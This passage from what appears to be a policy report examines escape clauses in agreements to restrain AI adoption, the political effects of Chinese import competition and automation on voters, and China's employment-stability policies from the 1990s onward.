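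Trade statistics could show the fall in exports, but the country would also need to prove that AI, rather than lower wages or a cheaper currency, gave its rivals their advantage. Rivals outside the agreement may openly advertise their use of AI, but members that are cheating will hide it, and proof would then require inspections or access to company records.

The main danger with this clause is that a government could use it to race ahead. A government in an ordinary recession could blame the limits and let its companies automate and take customers from foreign companies that held back. The advantage might also outlast the suspension. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that uses the exception goes back to cooperating the next year, and a tariff is easy to remove. But a company that has replaced 500 clerks with software is unlikely to rehire them when the suspension ends, and its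 new customers may stay.

The penalty therefore has to be substantial. In the two-country game, with an unrest cost of 5, a country that breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. A government that values each year 90 percent as much as the year before would put this future loss at 9, so a penalty between 2 and 9 would deter routine use of the safeguard without driving the government out of the agreement. At 70 percent, the future loss is worth only about 2.3, so the penalty would have to fall between 2 and 2.3. If suspending the agreement gave a country a lasting advantage, the minimum penalty would be above 2. This kind of safeguard could work only among fairly patient governments, and leaders who expect AI to decide their country's position within a few years may not be patient.

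| | Limits on foreign AI services | Suspension of a restraint agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sharp rise in unemployment in exposed occupations | Sharp loss of business to countries that use more AI |
| Proof needed | Foreign AI purchases rose and caused the job losses | Rivals' AI use, not wages or exchange rates, caused the loss |
| Likely abuse | Protecting domestic AI companies | Racing ahead during a recession |
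| Possible check | The same limits on domestic AI | Open records on AI use, and partners may lift the same limits |
| Ease of reversal | High, if companies can return to foreign suppliers | Low, because displaced workers and lost customers may not return |

Neither clause should copy the three-year bar on retaliation, since three years is a very long time in AI. A six-month bar for restrictions on foreign services would give a government some time to act while still exposing it to retaliation afterwards. Partners in a restraint agreement should probably be able to respond at once by lifting the same limits. This would make suspension less attractive, but one country's emergency could then release everyone from the agreement.

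Many countries could also want to use the exception in the same year. Rosendorff and Milner assume that political pressures in the two countries are unrelated, although they argue that linked shocks would not change their main result. A new AI system that can do most bookkeeping would reach every member at about the same time. If all of them suspended the limits, each would incur the penalty and none would gain an advantage, while bookkeepers everywhere would lose the protection just when they needed it.

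A safety agreement could probably do without such a clause. Major arms control treaties have often let countries withdraw after giving notice but not suspend their obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because interest groups are less involved in arms control, so leaders face fewer sudden demands to break an agreement. Suspending rules on AI testing during a wave of layoffs would also not help the people who had lost their jobs.

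## Imports from China, American voters and the question of blame

Negotiators put safeguards in trade agreements partly because they expect workers to turn against trade if they lose their jobs to imports. The growth of Chinese imports into the United States after 1990 let economists and political scientists test that expectation. Other researchers have asked whether people react the same way when machines take the jobs, which is closer to the situation with AI.

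### Which areas lost jobs

China's share of American spending on goods rose from 0.6 percent in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007, while the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Imports may not have caused this decline, because factories were also automating. To isolate the effect of imports, *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets, each a group of counties within which most people commute to work.

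The comparison works because areas specialize in different industries. Suppose American imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion, and one area has 1 percent of the country's furniture workers. The method assigns that area 1 percent of the increase, or $100 million. If the area has 50,000 workers in all industries, its exposure from furniture is $2,000 per worker. Its total exposure is the sum of these figures across all industries. An area that made goods China hardly exported could have just as many factory workers but very little exposure.

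Changes in American demand could distort this comparison. If Americans start buying more furniture, imports from China and jobs in American furniture factories may rise together, which would hide the harm from imports. The economists therefore used only the part of import growth predictable from China's sales to other rich countries. That part should mostly reflect changes in China, such as market reforms and its entry into the World Trade Organization. The method would fail if demand had shifted similarly across rich countries, but other approaches gave similar results.

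Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing employment fell by an extra 4.5 percent in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports, compared with an area at the 25th percentile. The share of residents with jobs fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8 percent. Few people moved away, but many went onto benefits. The dollar increase in disability payments per resident was more than thirty times the increase in payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance. In the main estimate, Chinese imports explain a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

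Critics at the Washington think tank AEI argue that the imports may have eliminated far fewer factory jobs than most people believe, or even raised the total number of factory jobs. The method cannot rule this out, because it measures how much worse exposed areas did than others, not how many jobs the whole country lost. It would miss, for instance, any help that cheap Chinese parts gave to factories everywhere. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) cites an estimate that Chinese imports caused 10 percent of manufacturing job losses in the 2000s, or nearly 20 percent with indirect effects. But local losses can change politics even if the country as a whole gains, because members of Congress answer to voters in their own districts or states.

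### How exposed areas voted

James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall applied the same comparison to the US House of Representatives between 1990 and 2010. Members whose districts faced more Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills, but their votes on other subjects did not change. They were no less likely to win re-election, perhaps because they had changed how they voted on trade. This is the most direct evidence that job displacement narrows the range of trade-opening agreements that can win approval at home, since the House votes on whether such agreements take effect.

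Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Kaveh Majlesi, studied American elections from 2000 to 2016 and found that counties exposed to competition from Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, exposed majority-white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and exposed majority-minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The economists called their evidence strong but not definitive.

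Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar shift in 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Nationalist and radical-right parties won more votes in regions more exposed to Chinese imports. Voters there seemed to react to how their region was doing, not only to their own job situation.

Bisbee and Rosendorff (2021), in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, argue that trade shocks produce isolationist attitudes mainly among people who already have reason to feel insecure. They measure insecurity by how far a worker would have to go, in both distance and type of work, to find another occupation. A machinist who loses a job to imports can be back at work within weeks if the town has three other machine shops, but might have to move or learn a different trade if there is no other shop.

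This definition suggests that AI could make many people insecure without closing any workplaces. If software took over bookkeeping, payroll and claims processing together, a bookkeeper would lose both the job and the most similar jobs to move to. But these workers live all over the country, so they might have less influence in any one district than furniture workers had in theirs.

### Tariffs that won votes without jobs

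In 2018 and 2019 the United States raised its average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21 percent, and China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8 to 21.8 percent. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Help for the Heartland?*, tracked the tariffs' effects on local jobs until 2023 and on presidential votes until 2024.

Each industry's protection score comes from multiplying three numbers: the size of the tariff increase, the targeted countries' share of the American market for the industry's goods, and the share of its output that the industry sold at home. With a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, an industry that sells 90 percent of its output at home, where China has a 30 percent market share, scores about 5. An industry that sells half its output at home, where China has a 5 percent share, scores about 0.5. An area's protection depended on which industries employed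 its residents.

The tariffs did not increase employment or earnings in the protected areas. Foreign retaliation reduced employment, especially in farming, but this effect faded. The American government paid farmers more than $23 billion in compensation.

The tariffs nevertheless helped the Republican Party. In late 2019, residents of protected areas supported tariffs more than people elsewhere did, and over the following years more of them came to identify as Republicans. Compared with 2016, these areas swung towards Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024. The swing was largest where Chinese imports had done the most damage in the 2000s, although employment in those places did no better than elsewhere. Foreign retaliation reduced Trump's gains only modestly. The shifts probably helped Republicans win federal elections, because many protected areas were in swing states, while retaliation fell mostly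 on Republican strongholds.

Residents of protected areas did not report larger increases in income, so they probably did not believe that the tariffs had made them richer. Autor and colleagues suggest that voters instead valued Trump's willingness to confront China on behalf of American workers. This explanation fits the pattern but is hard to prove, because the same places may have liked other parts of Trump's programme. The electoral reward was also not immediate, as earlier research linked foreign retaliation to sizable Republican losses in the 2018 congressional elections.

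In EIG's *2025 American Worker Survey Topline* (2025), only 3 percent of workers said raising tariffs was the first thing elected officials should do to make workers' lives better, while 41 percent chose reducing the cost of everyday essentials. This is compatible with the election results, because a small group of voters can decide a swing state, and people may approve of a tariff without putting it first.

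The election results are discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. If voters reward confrontation that brings back no jobs, a president may gain more from a public dispute with China than from an agreement that would quietly protect some workers. This could apply to an agreement to restrain AI as well as to a trade deal, even though the AI agreement would be meant to save jobs.

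### Does the cause of a factory closure matter?

Most of the job losses that politicians blame on trade have other causes, including automation and changes in what people buy. Di Tella and Rodrik tested whether the cause of job losses affects what people want the government to do. In the summer of 2018 they asked Americans to read a short news article about a garment factory with 900 workers, and they analysed 5,685 responses.

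In the control version, the factory simply announces its plans for the year. The other six versions differ only in why the factory is about to close, and all end with an employee's warning that many workers will become unemployed and the rest will have to accept lower pay. Each participant then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the workers financial help or training, or restrict clothing imports. The table shows the percentage who chose import restrictions, adjusted for differences between participants.

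| Cause of the closure | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (control) | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| New technology | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Falling demand | 15 | 9 | 29 |
| Bad management | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Production moves to France | 23 | 14 | 45 |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 29 | 16 | 56 |
| Production moves to Cambodia, where labour abuses can be common | 29 | 19 | 50 |

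"Everyone" also includes people who only leaned towards one of the candidates.

Foreign competition had by far the largest effect. The articles about France and Cambodia differed only in the country's name, but 6 percent more of the participants chose import restrictions after reading the Cambodian version. Participants may have assumed that Cambodian factories treat workers badly, or they may have felt closer to France.

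Automation also increased support for import restrictions, although imports had not caused that closure. Support for financial help barely rose. About 70 percent of the control group already wanted it, and the share fell when production moved abroad. Bad management was the only cause that clearly increased support for financial help. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward incompetent managers with a tariff, which helps employers as well as workers.

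These results support the claim that displacement leads to protectionism, but their relevance to AI is limited because participants could not choose to tax the machines, regulate them or slow their introduction. Import restrictions were the only option for anyone who wanted to keep the factory open rather than compensate its workers after it closed. Some of the 14 percent who chose them after reading about new technology might have preferred to restrict the technology.

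The choice of policies may also explain why other researchers found less difference. People surveyed for *Secular Economic Challenges and Public Support for Policy Interventions* (2022) judged policies in much the same way whether the threat came from technology or globalization. Its conclusion is about social policies, and a laid-off worker needs income and training whatever caused the layoff. The cause matters more for tariffs because they target foreign competitors.

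*Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, suggests why foreign competition provokes a stronger reaction than automation. When a firm moves production abroad, people can identify a group of outsiders who gain from their loss, whereas no such group gains when a firm installs robots. This would explain why populist leaders attack offshoring more often than automation, even though automation has probably displaced more workers.

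People may also doubt that the government can do much about technology. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) compared American counties in federal elections from 2000 to 2016. Robots and Chinese imports reduced incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell significantly only in the counties with more robots. In a survey experiment, the researchers traced this difference to people's beliefs about whether government action would work. Tariffs are an obvious response to imports, but no policy for robots is as familiar, so some people harmed by robots may give up on politics.

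### Blaming foreigners for automation

People who lose work to machines may blame foreigners. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a national survey, workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour tighter limits on immigration. The pattern also appeared among people whose work faces little import competition, such as teachers and restaurant servers, which suggests that competition from imports does not fully explain it. Only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

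*Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) studied this reaction with a survey experiment. Americans generally view technology positively, even though they worry that it will displace workers. Wu argues that they therefore respond to the threat by supporting policies against outsiders instead of restrictions on technology, believing that these policies will improve wages and job prospects. A worker who would not want to ban self-checkout machines might still want fewer immigrants competing for the remaining shop jobs.

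Political scientist Baobao Zhang found that information about automation barely affected people's policy preferences. Participants in three studies saw evidence that automation threatened jobs far more than trade or immigration did, but they kept their views on both, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The information also did not increase support for preparing workers for future disruption, Zhang explained in a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019).

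Wu and Zhang disagree less than it seems. Zhang tested whether people would become friendlier to trade and immigration once they learned that machines were the larger threat. They did not, as Wu's argument would predict. Someone who sees import barriers as a remedy for any job loss has no reason to abandon them on learning that a robot was responsible. Wu and Zhang do disagree about whether reminding people of automation makes them more hostile to foreigners. Wu's results suggest that it does, at least for some people and some policies.

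An average effect can also be near zero because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on jobs. The information reduced their worries overall, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their earlier beliefs, and some groups moved in opposite directions.

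Studies of voting show a clearer effect of automation than Zhang's experiments do. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 and found that people more exposed to industrial robots were more supportive of the radical right. Inkstick Media (2022) quotes their explanation that workers with skills "complementary to the new technologies" benefit, while those who are easier to replace with machines lose out. Carl Frey and colleagues also linked exposure to robots with votes for Trump in 2016.

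One likely reason for the difference is that an experiment lasts minutes, while the voting studies cover years of lost jobs and falling status. During those years, workers also heard parties blame immigrants and foreign competitors, and they could vote for those parties without thinking about robots.

Robots could raise a party's share of the vote while reducing turnout. Suppose 60 people in an American town vote Democratic and 40 vote Republican. If 10 of the Democrats lose their jobs to robots and stop voting, the Republican share rises from 40 to 44 percent, although nobody has changed sides. So the turnout results of Chugunova and colleagues don't contradict the evidence on the radical right, but they make it harder to tell how many people have changed sides because of automation.

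### What people want done about AI

Many people now expect AI to eliminate jobs. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41 percent of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who saw no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce employment and 64 percent wanted politicians to act on AI and automation. Other participants read a fictional political statement. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

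The pessimistic statement increased the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced one by 4 points. The optimistic statement reduced it by 2.6 points. But all three slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Readers of the pessimistic statement were also more likely to want a tax on robots than readers of the optimistic one. The policies listed did not include tariffs, so the experiment did not test whether fear of AI makes people want to restrict imports.

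Participants who wanted the government to act rarely took action themselves. Almost 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 percent did. Just over half of these signatures were for a petition to promote the technology while protecting workers. None of the political statements made people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced willingness by about 3 points. Public concern about AI is therefore widespread, but it was not intense, at least in 2024.

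People who see AI do their own work may react differently. In a 2025 experiment described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for redistribution. This resembles the unions' complaint about Trade Adjustment Assistance, since people who still have a job would rather keep it than receive money after losing it.

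Using AI can have almost the opposite effect. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI felt no more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but also more supportive of progressive social policy. People may see AI as a helpful tool when they use it on a task and as a replacement when they watch it do a familiar job, which might explain the contrast with Anelli's workers.

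Attitudes also depend on what people want from work. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports on a survey in four countries. Among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its own sake tended to see AI's political impact more negatively. They also tended to want more redistribution, as did those who worked mainly for pay. These are correlations, but they suggest that an income alone would not satisfy everyone who lost their job.

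Several other studies have found demand for a slowdown. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a paper on how parliaments in 33 countries debate AI and work, cites research showing that people want to slow technological change, regulate AI and protect jobs, as well as receive compensation. Others want faster digitalization, depending on whether they expect to gain from it. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) call policies that would prevent technological change "protectionist". These policies would protect workers from machines rather than from foreigners, so a person can support both them and an international agreement to restrain AI.

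There is also evidence that fear of AI could lead to ordinary protectionism. In a survey Vandenbroeck describes, most respondents favoured retraining and stronger safety nets as a response to AI job losses, but many also supported new barriers to trade and immigration. Respondents could approve of several policies at once, so the survey is a weaker measure of their priorities than Di Tella and Rodrik's forced choice. But it includes protectionism as an option, which most AI experiments leave out.

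Whether voters would accept restraint may depend on how much they care about competition with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered American voters. Asked to choose, they preferred regulation even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. In the two-country game, such voters would put a lower value on market share, *s*, than politicians who favour racing do. A government that adopted its voters' values would be less tempted to break a restraint agreement.

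The poll is weaker evidence than the tariff elections. It asked about rules for safety and data security rather than limits to protect jobs, and respondents could agree to a hypothetical trade-off without facing its consequences. In an election, an opponent would also call the same rules a gift to China.

None of these experiments shows whether fear of job loss makes people want international rules on AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registered plan for an experiment in June 2026, lists redistribution, AI regulation and taxes on capital among its main outcomes, but not tariffs or international agreements. A worker who wants national limits on AI may not have considered whether other countries would need to adopt them too. Researchers could explain to workers that national limits might let firms abroad take business from firms at home, then ask whether they still want the limits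 and whether a treaty would change their answer.

### Would it matter if the AI were foreign?

The AI experiments of Battiston, Anelli and Haslberger also did not compare foreign with domestic AI. The evidence on factory closures suggests that people could react very differently to the two. Changing only the name of a country in a newspaper article increased demand for import restrictions, and Baccini and his co-authors argue that people react most strongly when outsiders gain. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, similarly argues that the politics of AI will depend on who people think wins and loses from it.

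If a bank in Ohio replaces its clerks with American software, the obvious winners are the bank and an American technology company. Angry clerks then have reason to demand taxes or regulation at home. If the bank buys Chinese software, a politician can describe the same layoffs as a trade problem and call for a ban. But the clerks would be no better off if the ban led the bank to buy American software instead.

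The United States and China produce most of the leading AI models, so workers there who lose jobs to AI will mostly lose them to domestic software. Workers in Europe and elsewhere will more often lose theirs to imported software. If they react as Di Tella and Rodrik's participants did, AI may create more demand for trade barriers in those places than in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

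But American workers could also blame China for layoffs caused by American AI. Wu's work shows that people can direct their anger over technology at foreigners, and companies may say that competition with China forced them to automate. Whether workers blame China will depend partly on what politicians tell them. Battiston and colleagues cite research by Sophie Borwein and others which found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers the way offshoring did. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?* (2024), Borwein and her co-authors nevertheless see growing incentives for parties to claim the issue.

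### Evidence from China

Chinese workers cannot vote out a government that fails to protect them, so economists have looked for the political effects of job loss outside elections. Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li (2023) studied the slowdown in China's exports between 2013 and 2015 with a method similar to the one used for American imports. They compared cities and their surrounding areas by how much each depended on products for which world demand had weakened.

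Areas with a sharper slowdown had more strikes. Local governments there emphasised stability more in official reports and spent more on public security and social programmes. Beijing was also more likely to replace the local Communist Party secretary where there were more strikes than the slowdown would predict. Job losses thus put pressure on Chinese officials too, through their superiors' fear of unrest rather than through elections.

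The study does not show whom the strikers blamed or whether they wanted trade barriers. Strikers usually make demands of an employer or a local government, not a foreign competitor. American voters reacted to Chinese imports by rewarding a president for confronting China abroad. In China, the study found that officials responded at home with policing and social spending, which would not by themselves prevent an international agreement.

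## China's employment-stability policy from the 1990s to 2025

Chinese officials have been trying to prevent unrest over lost jobs since the 1990s, before the strikes of 2013 to 2015. The government's aim, often called employment stability, is to avoid large or sudden job losses, which it treats as a threat to social order. Some of its methods have also affected workers in other countries.

### Why unemployment worries Chinese leaders

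The Communist Party does not compete in elections and bases much of its authority on economic growth. If millions of people lose their jobs at once, they may question that authority, perhaps together. In February 2009 Chen Xiwen, a senior adviser on rural policy, called jobless migrants "a new factor concerning social stability", according to UNIAN's *China official says 20 million migrants lost jobs* (2009).

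Many workers also have little to live on without a job. Migrants from the countryside usually keep their rural household registration, which denies them the welfare benefits of registered city residents. *China's Employment Crisis* (Schucher, 2009) describes a job as the most effective form of social security in a country without a comprehensive system.

Local officials have a personal interest in preventing unrest because they can lose their posts if there are too many strikes. SCCEI's *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, a Stanford summary of the research on the 2013–2015 strikes, adds that this pressure especially affects younger officials, who have more of their careers ahead of them.

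Unemployment may threaten the party less than its leaders fear. Schucher doubted in 2009 that jobless migrants could organize, and thought people who expected the crisis to weaken the party underestimated its ability to adapt. Displacement has not always alarmed leaders, either. Sheehan thinks they learned from four decades of rapid growth that most displaced people would end up better off, as long as the economy kept expanding.

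### Layoffs at state firms

In the late 1990s the government let state-owned firms shed workers to become competitive. Schucher puts the number at 30 to 40 million. The Chinese economist Hu Angang estimated that as many as 46 million jobs disappeared between 1995 and 2000, according to *Labour Market Reform* (2002). Brookings' *Zhu Rongji's Promise* reports that the state railways alone cut almost 4 million jobs. From 1998 to 2004, six in ten workers at state-owned firms lost their jobs, according to the China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour rights group.

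Officially, most of these people had temporarily "left their posts" and were not unemployed. They kept a formal tie to their old employer, which was supposed to set up a re-employment centre for them. The centre paid them a living allowance slightly higher than local unemployment insurance and made pension and medical contributions for them. According to China Daily's *Promoting Re-employment* (2004), the local government, the firm and social insurance funds generally each provided a third of the money.

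A worker could stay in a centre for up to three years, then draw unemployment insurance for up to two, and after that apply for the minimum allowance open to all poor city residents. Someone who lost a job in 1998 and never found another would have moved to unemployment insurance in 2001 and to the minimum allowance in 2003.

About 24 million people registered at the centres between 1998 and 2003, and nearly 19 million of them found new jobs, by the government's count. Trade Adjustment Assistance certified 1.3 million American workers in its busiest period of similar length. The Chinese figures do not include what the new jobs paid or how long they lasted. The scheme also had a weakness, since a firm dismissing half its staff might not have been able to pay its third of the funding.

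The centres did not prevent protests. *Labour Market Reform* cites broadcasts, mostly from Hong Kong, about street demonstrations by workers and pensioners, which seemed to be growing more frequent. Schucher describes a wave of strikes at the end of the decade and says the next leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, responded by extending reform to social policy.

### Joining the World Trade Organization during the layoffs

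The Chinese government was worried about jobs, but its top leaders still accepted an agreement that exposed Chinese firms to foreign competition. In *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA*, Lai (2001) describes how they overruled the many officials who wanted a delay.

In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington and offered to cut tariffs and open China's telecommunications, banking and insurance markets. President Clinton did not accept, because he feared that Republicans in Congress would block the deal. In China, six ministries, including the labour ministry, and a state bureau demanded to know who had approved the offer. All were responsible for areas that foreign competition would threaten. Zhu reportedly told the Politburo that he would resign if he had done harm. The next month an American-led bombing campaign hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and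 the talks stopped for four months. The two countries signed a deal on 15 November.

Lai attributes this result partly to secrecy. President Jiang Zemin and a few colleagues took the decision away from the ministries and told the media to avoid sensational coverage, which left opponents without a public platform. In Putnam's terms, the ministries' fears would have shrunk the win-set, and the leaders enlarged it by reducing how many people had to consent. An American president could not have done this, because Congress had to vote on China's permanent trade status.

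Zhu could also use foreign demands to push reforms through at home. State firms wanted to keep their monopolies, and many officials profited from controlling them. WTO membership would give foreign governments and companies the right to insist on common rules, so reformers could present unpopular changes as obligations. Officials at the 1978 Bonn summit had used foreign pressure in much the same way. Cao Jianming, a legal scholar who prepared a final cost-benefit analysis for the government, argued that protection only prolonged inefficiency. He pointed to Chinese colour television makers, which had lost most of the home market to foreign brands but won it back within a few years.

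It is hard to tell how much these outside commitments achieved. The mass layoffs were under way before the November 1999 agreement, so it cannot have started them, although Brookings thinks that firms and ministries made many of the cuts in anticipation of joining the WTO. Zweig, in *China's Stalled "Fifth Wave"*, found that much of Zhu's wider programme had stalled by late 2000. Tan, in *How the WTO Changed China*, concludes that membership strengthened reformers for at least a few years before the effect slowed and then reversed. Lai also lists about a dozen other motives for joining, such as escaping Congress's yearly review of China's trade status and joining no later than Taiwan.

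One argument for joining was that it would create jobs. One forecast predicted that membership would add 3 percent to China's output and create 10 million jobs, about as many as there were unemployed people. The jobs figure did not match the forecast's own assumption of 5 million jobs for each percentage point of growth, which would make 15 million. The rule of thumb ten years later was about 1 million jobs per point, which would make only 3 million.

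Concern for employment also shaped the terms. The United States wanted to keep its textile quotas until 2010 rather than 2005. China refused, partly because textiles and clothing employed more people than any other manufacturing industry, and accepted special safeguards against its exports instead. It also kept the state's monopoly on selling fertilizer to protect farmers' incomes. Concern about jobs was therefore a reason both to resist the agreement and to want it, since ministries feared losses in protected industries while the leaders hoped for new jobs in export industries.

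### The crisis of 2008–2009

The export jobs that followed depended on foreign customers. When the global financial crisis cut demand, around 670,000 Chinese factories closed. In February 2009, Chen Xiwen announced that about 20 million migrant workers, 15.3 percent of the total, had gone home without a job (Xinhua, *20m jobless migrant workers return home*, 2009). That figure came from a survey of 150 villages that gave too much weight to poor ones. In March, the National Bureau of Statistics lowered the estimate to about 11 million, based on a survey of 7,000 villages. The official urban unemployment rate rose only from 4 to 4.2 percent because it excluded migrants.

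Chinese officials said the economy had to grow by at least 8 percent a year to avoid unrest, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Officials' Early Response to Unemployment and "Social Unrest" During Downturn* (2009). They assumed that each percentage point of growth created about a million jobs, so 8 percent growth would create about 8 million. Retirements would free enough posts for the rest of the 9 million people entering the labour market each year. But this calculation left out most of the people already out of work. Schucher estimated that up to 42 million people would be looking for work in 2009, when the government hoped to provide about 15 million jobs.

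In November 2008 the government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion), although it was unclear how much was new spending. Much of it went into railways, housing and other construction, which employs many people. A separate plan set aside 850 billion yuan for basic medical care by 2011, partly so that households would feel safe enough to save less and spend more.

The government also pressed firms not to dismiss people. Employers planning to lay off more than 20 workers, or a tenth of their staff, had to give 30 days' notice. China Daily's *Government reacts to return of rural migrants* (2008) reported that Hubei province told large state firms to cut pay before jobs. Hubei and Shandong also required official approval for larger layoffs. One official explained that stability now mattered more than economic development, according to China Economic Review's *Stability is job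 one*.

These orders conflicted with the government's own plans for more advanced industry. In November 2008, Wang Yang, the party leader of Guangdong, the main export province, said his government would not rescue "backward enterprises". Premier Wen then toured the south and promised full support for small and medium-sized firms. Wang reversed his position under pressure from Beijing.

### Export refunds and the G20 pledge

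China also helped exporters directly by refunding value-added tax (VAT). Chinese firms pay this tax, usually 17 percent, on the materials they buy. Most countries with a VAT refund all of it on exports, but China refunds only part of it for most products and often changes the amount. Gourdon, Monjon and Poncet (2014), in *Incomplete VAT Rebates to Exporters*, calculate that the average refund fell from 84 percent of the tax in 2002 to 53 percent in 2008, then rose to 63 percent in 2009.

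Suppose a factory exports $100 of goods and uses no duty-free imported materials. Under the Chinese formula, its unrefunded tax is the value of the exports multiplied by the gap between the tax rate and the refund rate. With a tax rate of 17 percent, the factory would lose about $8 at the average refund rate of 2008, which was about 9 percent, and about $6.30 at the 2009 average of about 10.7 percent. The difference is large for firms with thin margins. Evenett, Fritz and Jing (2012), in *Beyond dollar exchange-rate targeting*, estimate that raising the refund rate by one percentage point makes a typical exporter 12 percent more profitable.

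Gourdon and colleagues estimate that raising the export refund by one percentage point can increase the quantity exported by 7 percent. To separate the effect of the refund from everything else that changed, they used a rule that denies refunds to factories that only assemble materials owned by a foreign customer. Refunds should have less effect on products made mainly in such factories, and they did. Applied to the average increase of 1.7 points in 2009, the estimate implies that exports were about 12 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. This figure is rough because the increases varied widely between products.

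While China was raising these refunds, it was also promising not to turn to protectionism. The leaders of the G20, a group of 19 large economies and the European Union, met in Washington on 15 November 2008. In their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), they promised that for 12 months they would not raise new barriers to trade or investment, impose new export restrictions, or stimulate exports in ways inconsistent with WTO rules. They later extended the pledge.

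The pledge ruled out all new import barriers, including those that WTO rules allow, but it ruled out help for exporters only if that help broke WTO rules. Those rules let governments refund tax on exported goods, up to the amount firms have paid, so China could raise its refunds and keep its promise. Governments that feared unemployment at the same time reached an agreement within weeks, but it carried no penalties and did not cover these refunds, which were one of the main ways of moving job losses abroad.

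### Why some countries raised barriers in the 1930s

The G20 leaders had the Great Depression in mind, when governments restricted trade in the hope of saving jobs. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009) argue in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* that how much each country restricted trade depended largely on whether it could use monetary policy.

If a country on the gold standard cut interest rates to revive its economy, investors moved their gold elsewhere, so it had to keep rates high during the slump to hold its currency's value. It could wait for wages and prices to fall, restrict imports and foreign payments, or abandon gold. Britain abandoned gold in September 1931, and about 20 countries followed. Their goods became cheaper abroad, which put more pressure on the countries that stayed on gold. Within 16 months, 23 countries had raised their tariffs across the board.

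Eichengreen and Irwin compared 40 countries between 1928 and 1935 and found that tariffs rose more in those that kept their currency's gold value. Countries that instead controlled foreign payments imported about 26 percent less than the change in their output would predict. The cause could have run the other way if governments that disliked free trade also favoured gold, so Eichengreen and Irwin looked only at attachment to gold that came from older history, such as a country's position as a financial centre or its experience of high inflation in the 1920s. The pattern remained, although financial-centre status alone was a weak predictor of which countries stayed on gold.

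France is further evidence, because it cut its tariffs by 15 to 20 percent the month after it devalued in 1936. Britain is the main exception. It had freed itself to cut interest rates but still introduced a general tariff of 10 percent in February 1932. Eichengreen and Irwin attribute this to the election victory of the Conservatives, who had wanted tariffs for decades, and to worries that foreigners would withdraw their money.

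In 2008 China could stimulate its economy and did not impose a wave of tariffs, which fits their finding. This is a weak test, because most other large economies could also stimulate theirs.

The type of stimulus also matters to other countries. Cutting interest rates in the 1930s lowered the value of a country's currency, which helped its exporters at its neighbours' expense. French officials responded with trade penalties against the countries that had devalued (Albers 2019, *Currency devaluations*). Government spending instead helps neighbouring countries, because some of the money goes on imports. The government doing the spending may then complain that its neighbours benefit without paying.

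China's spending on railways and housing was the helpful type of stimulus, but its export refunds were not. Eichengreen and Irwin point out that a devaluation amounts to an export subsidy combined with an import tariff. A higher refund works like the export subsidy.

In 2009 they advised governments to use stimulus to avoid protectionism, but stimulus may be less useful against displacement by AI. It replaces missing demand, whereas a clerk whose work software can do might stay unemployed in a booming economy. Governments without a good remedy for that kind of job loss would be more like the countries on the gold standard.

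### From the "six stabilities" to youth unemployment

American tariffs were the next cause for alarm. In July 2018 the Politburo named "six stabilities" for the government to maintain, listing employment first, followed by finance, foreign trade, foreign investment, investment and expectations. In 2019 the government ranked an "employment-first policy" alongside fiscal and monetary policy, so officials had to consider jobs when setting budgets and interest rates.

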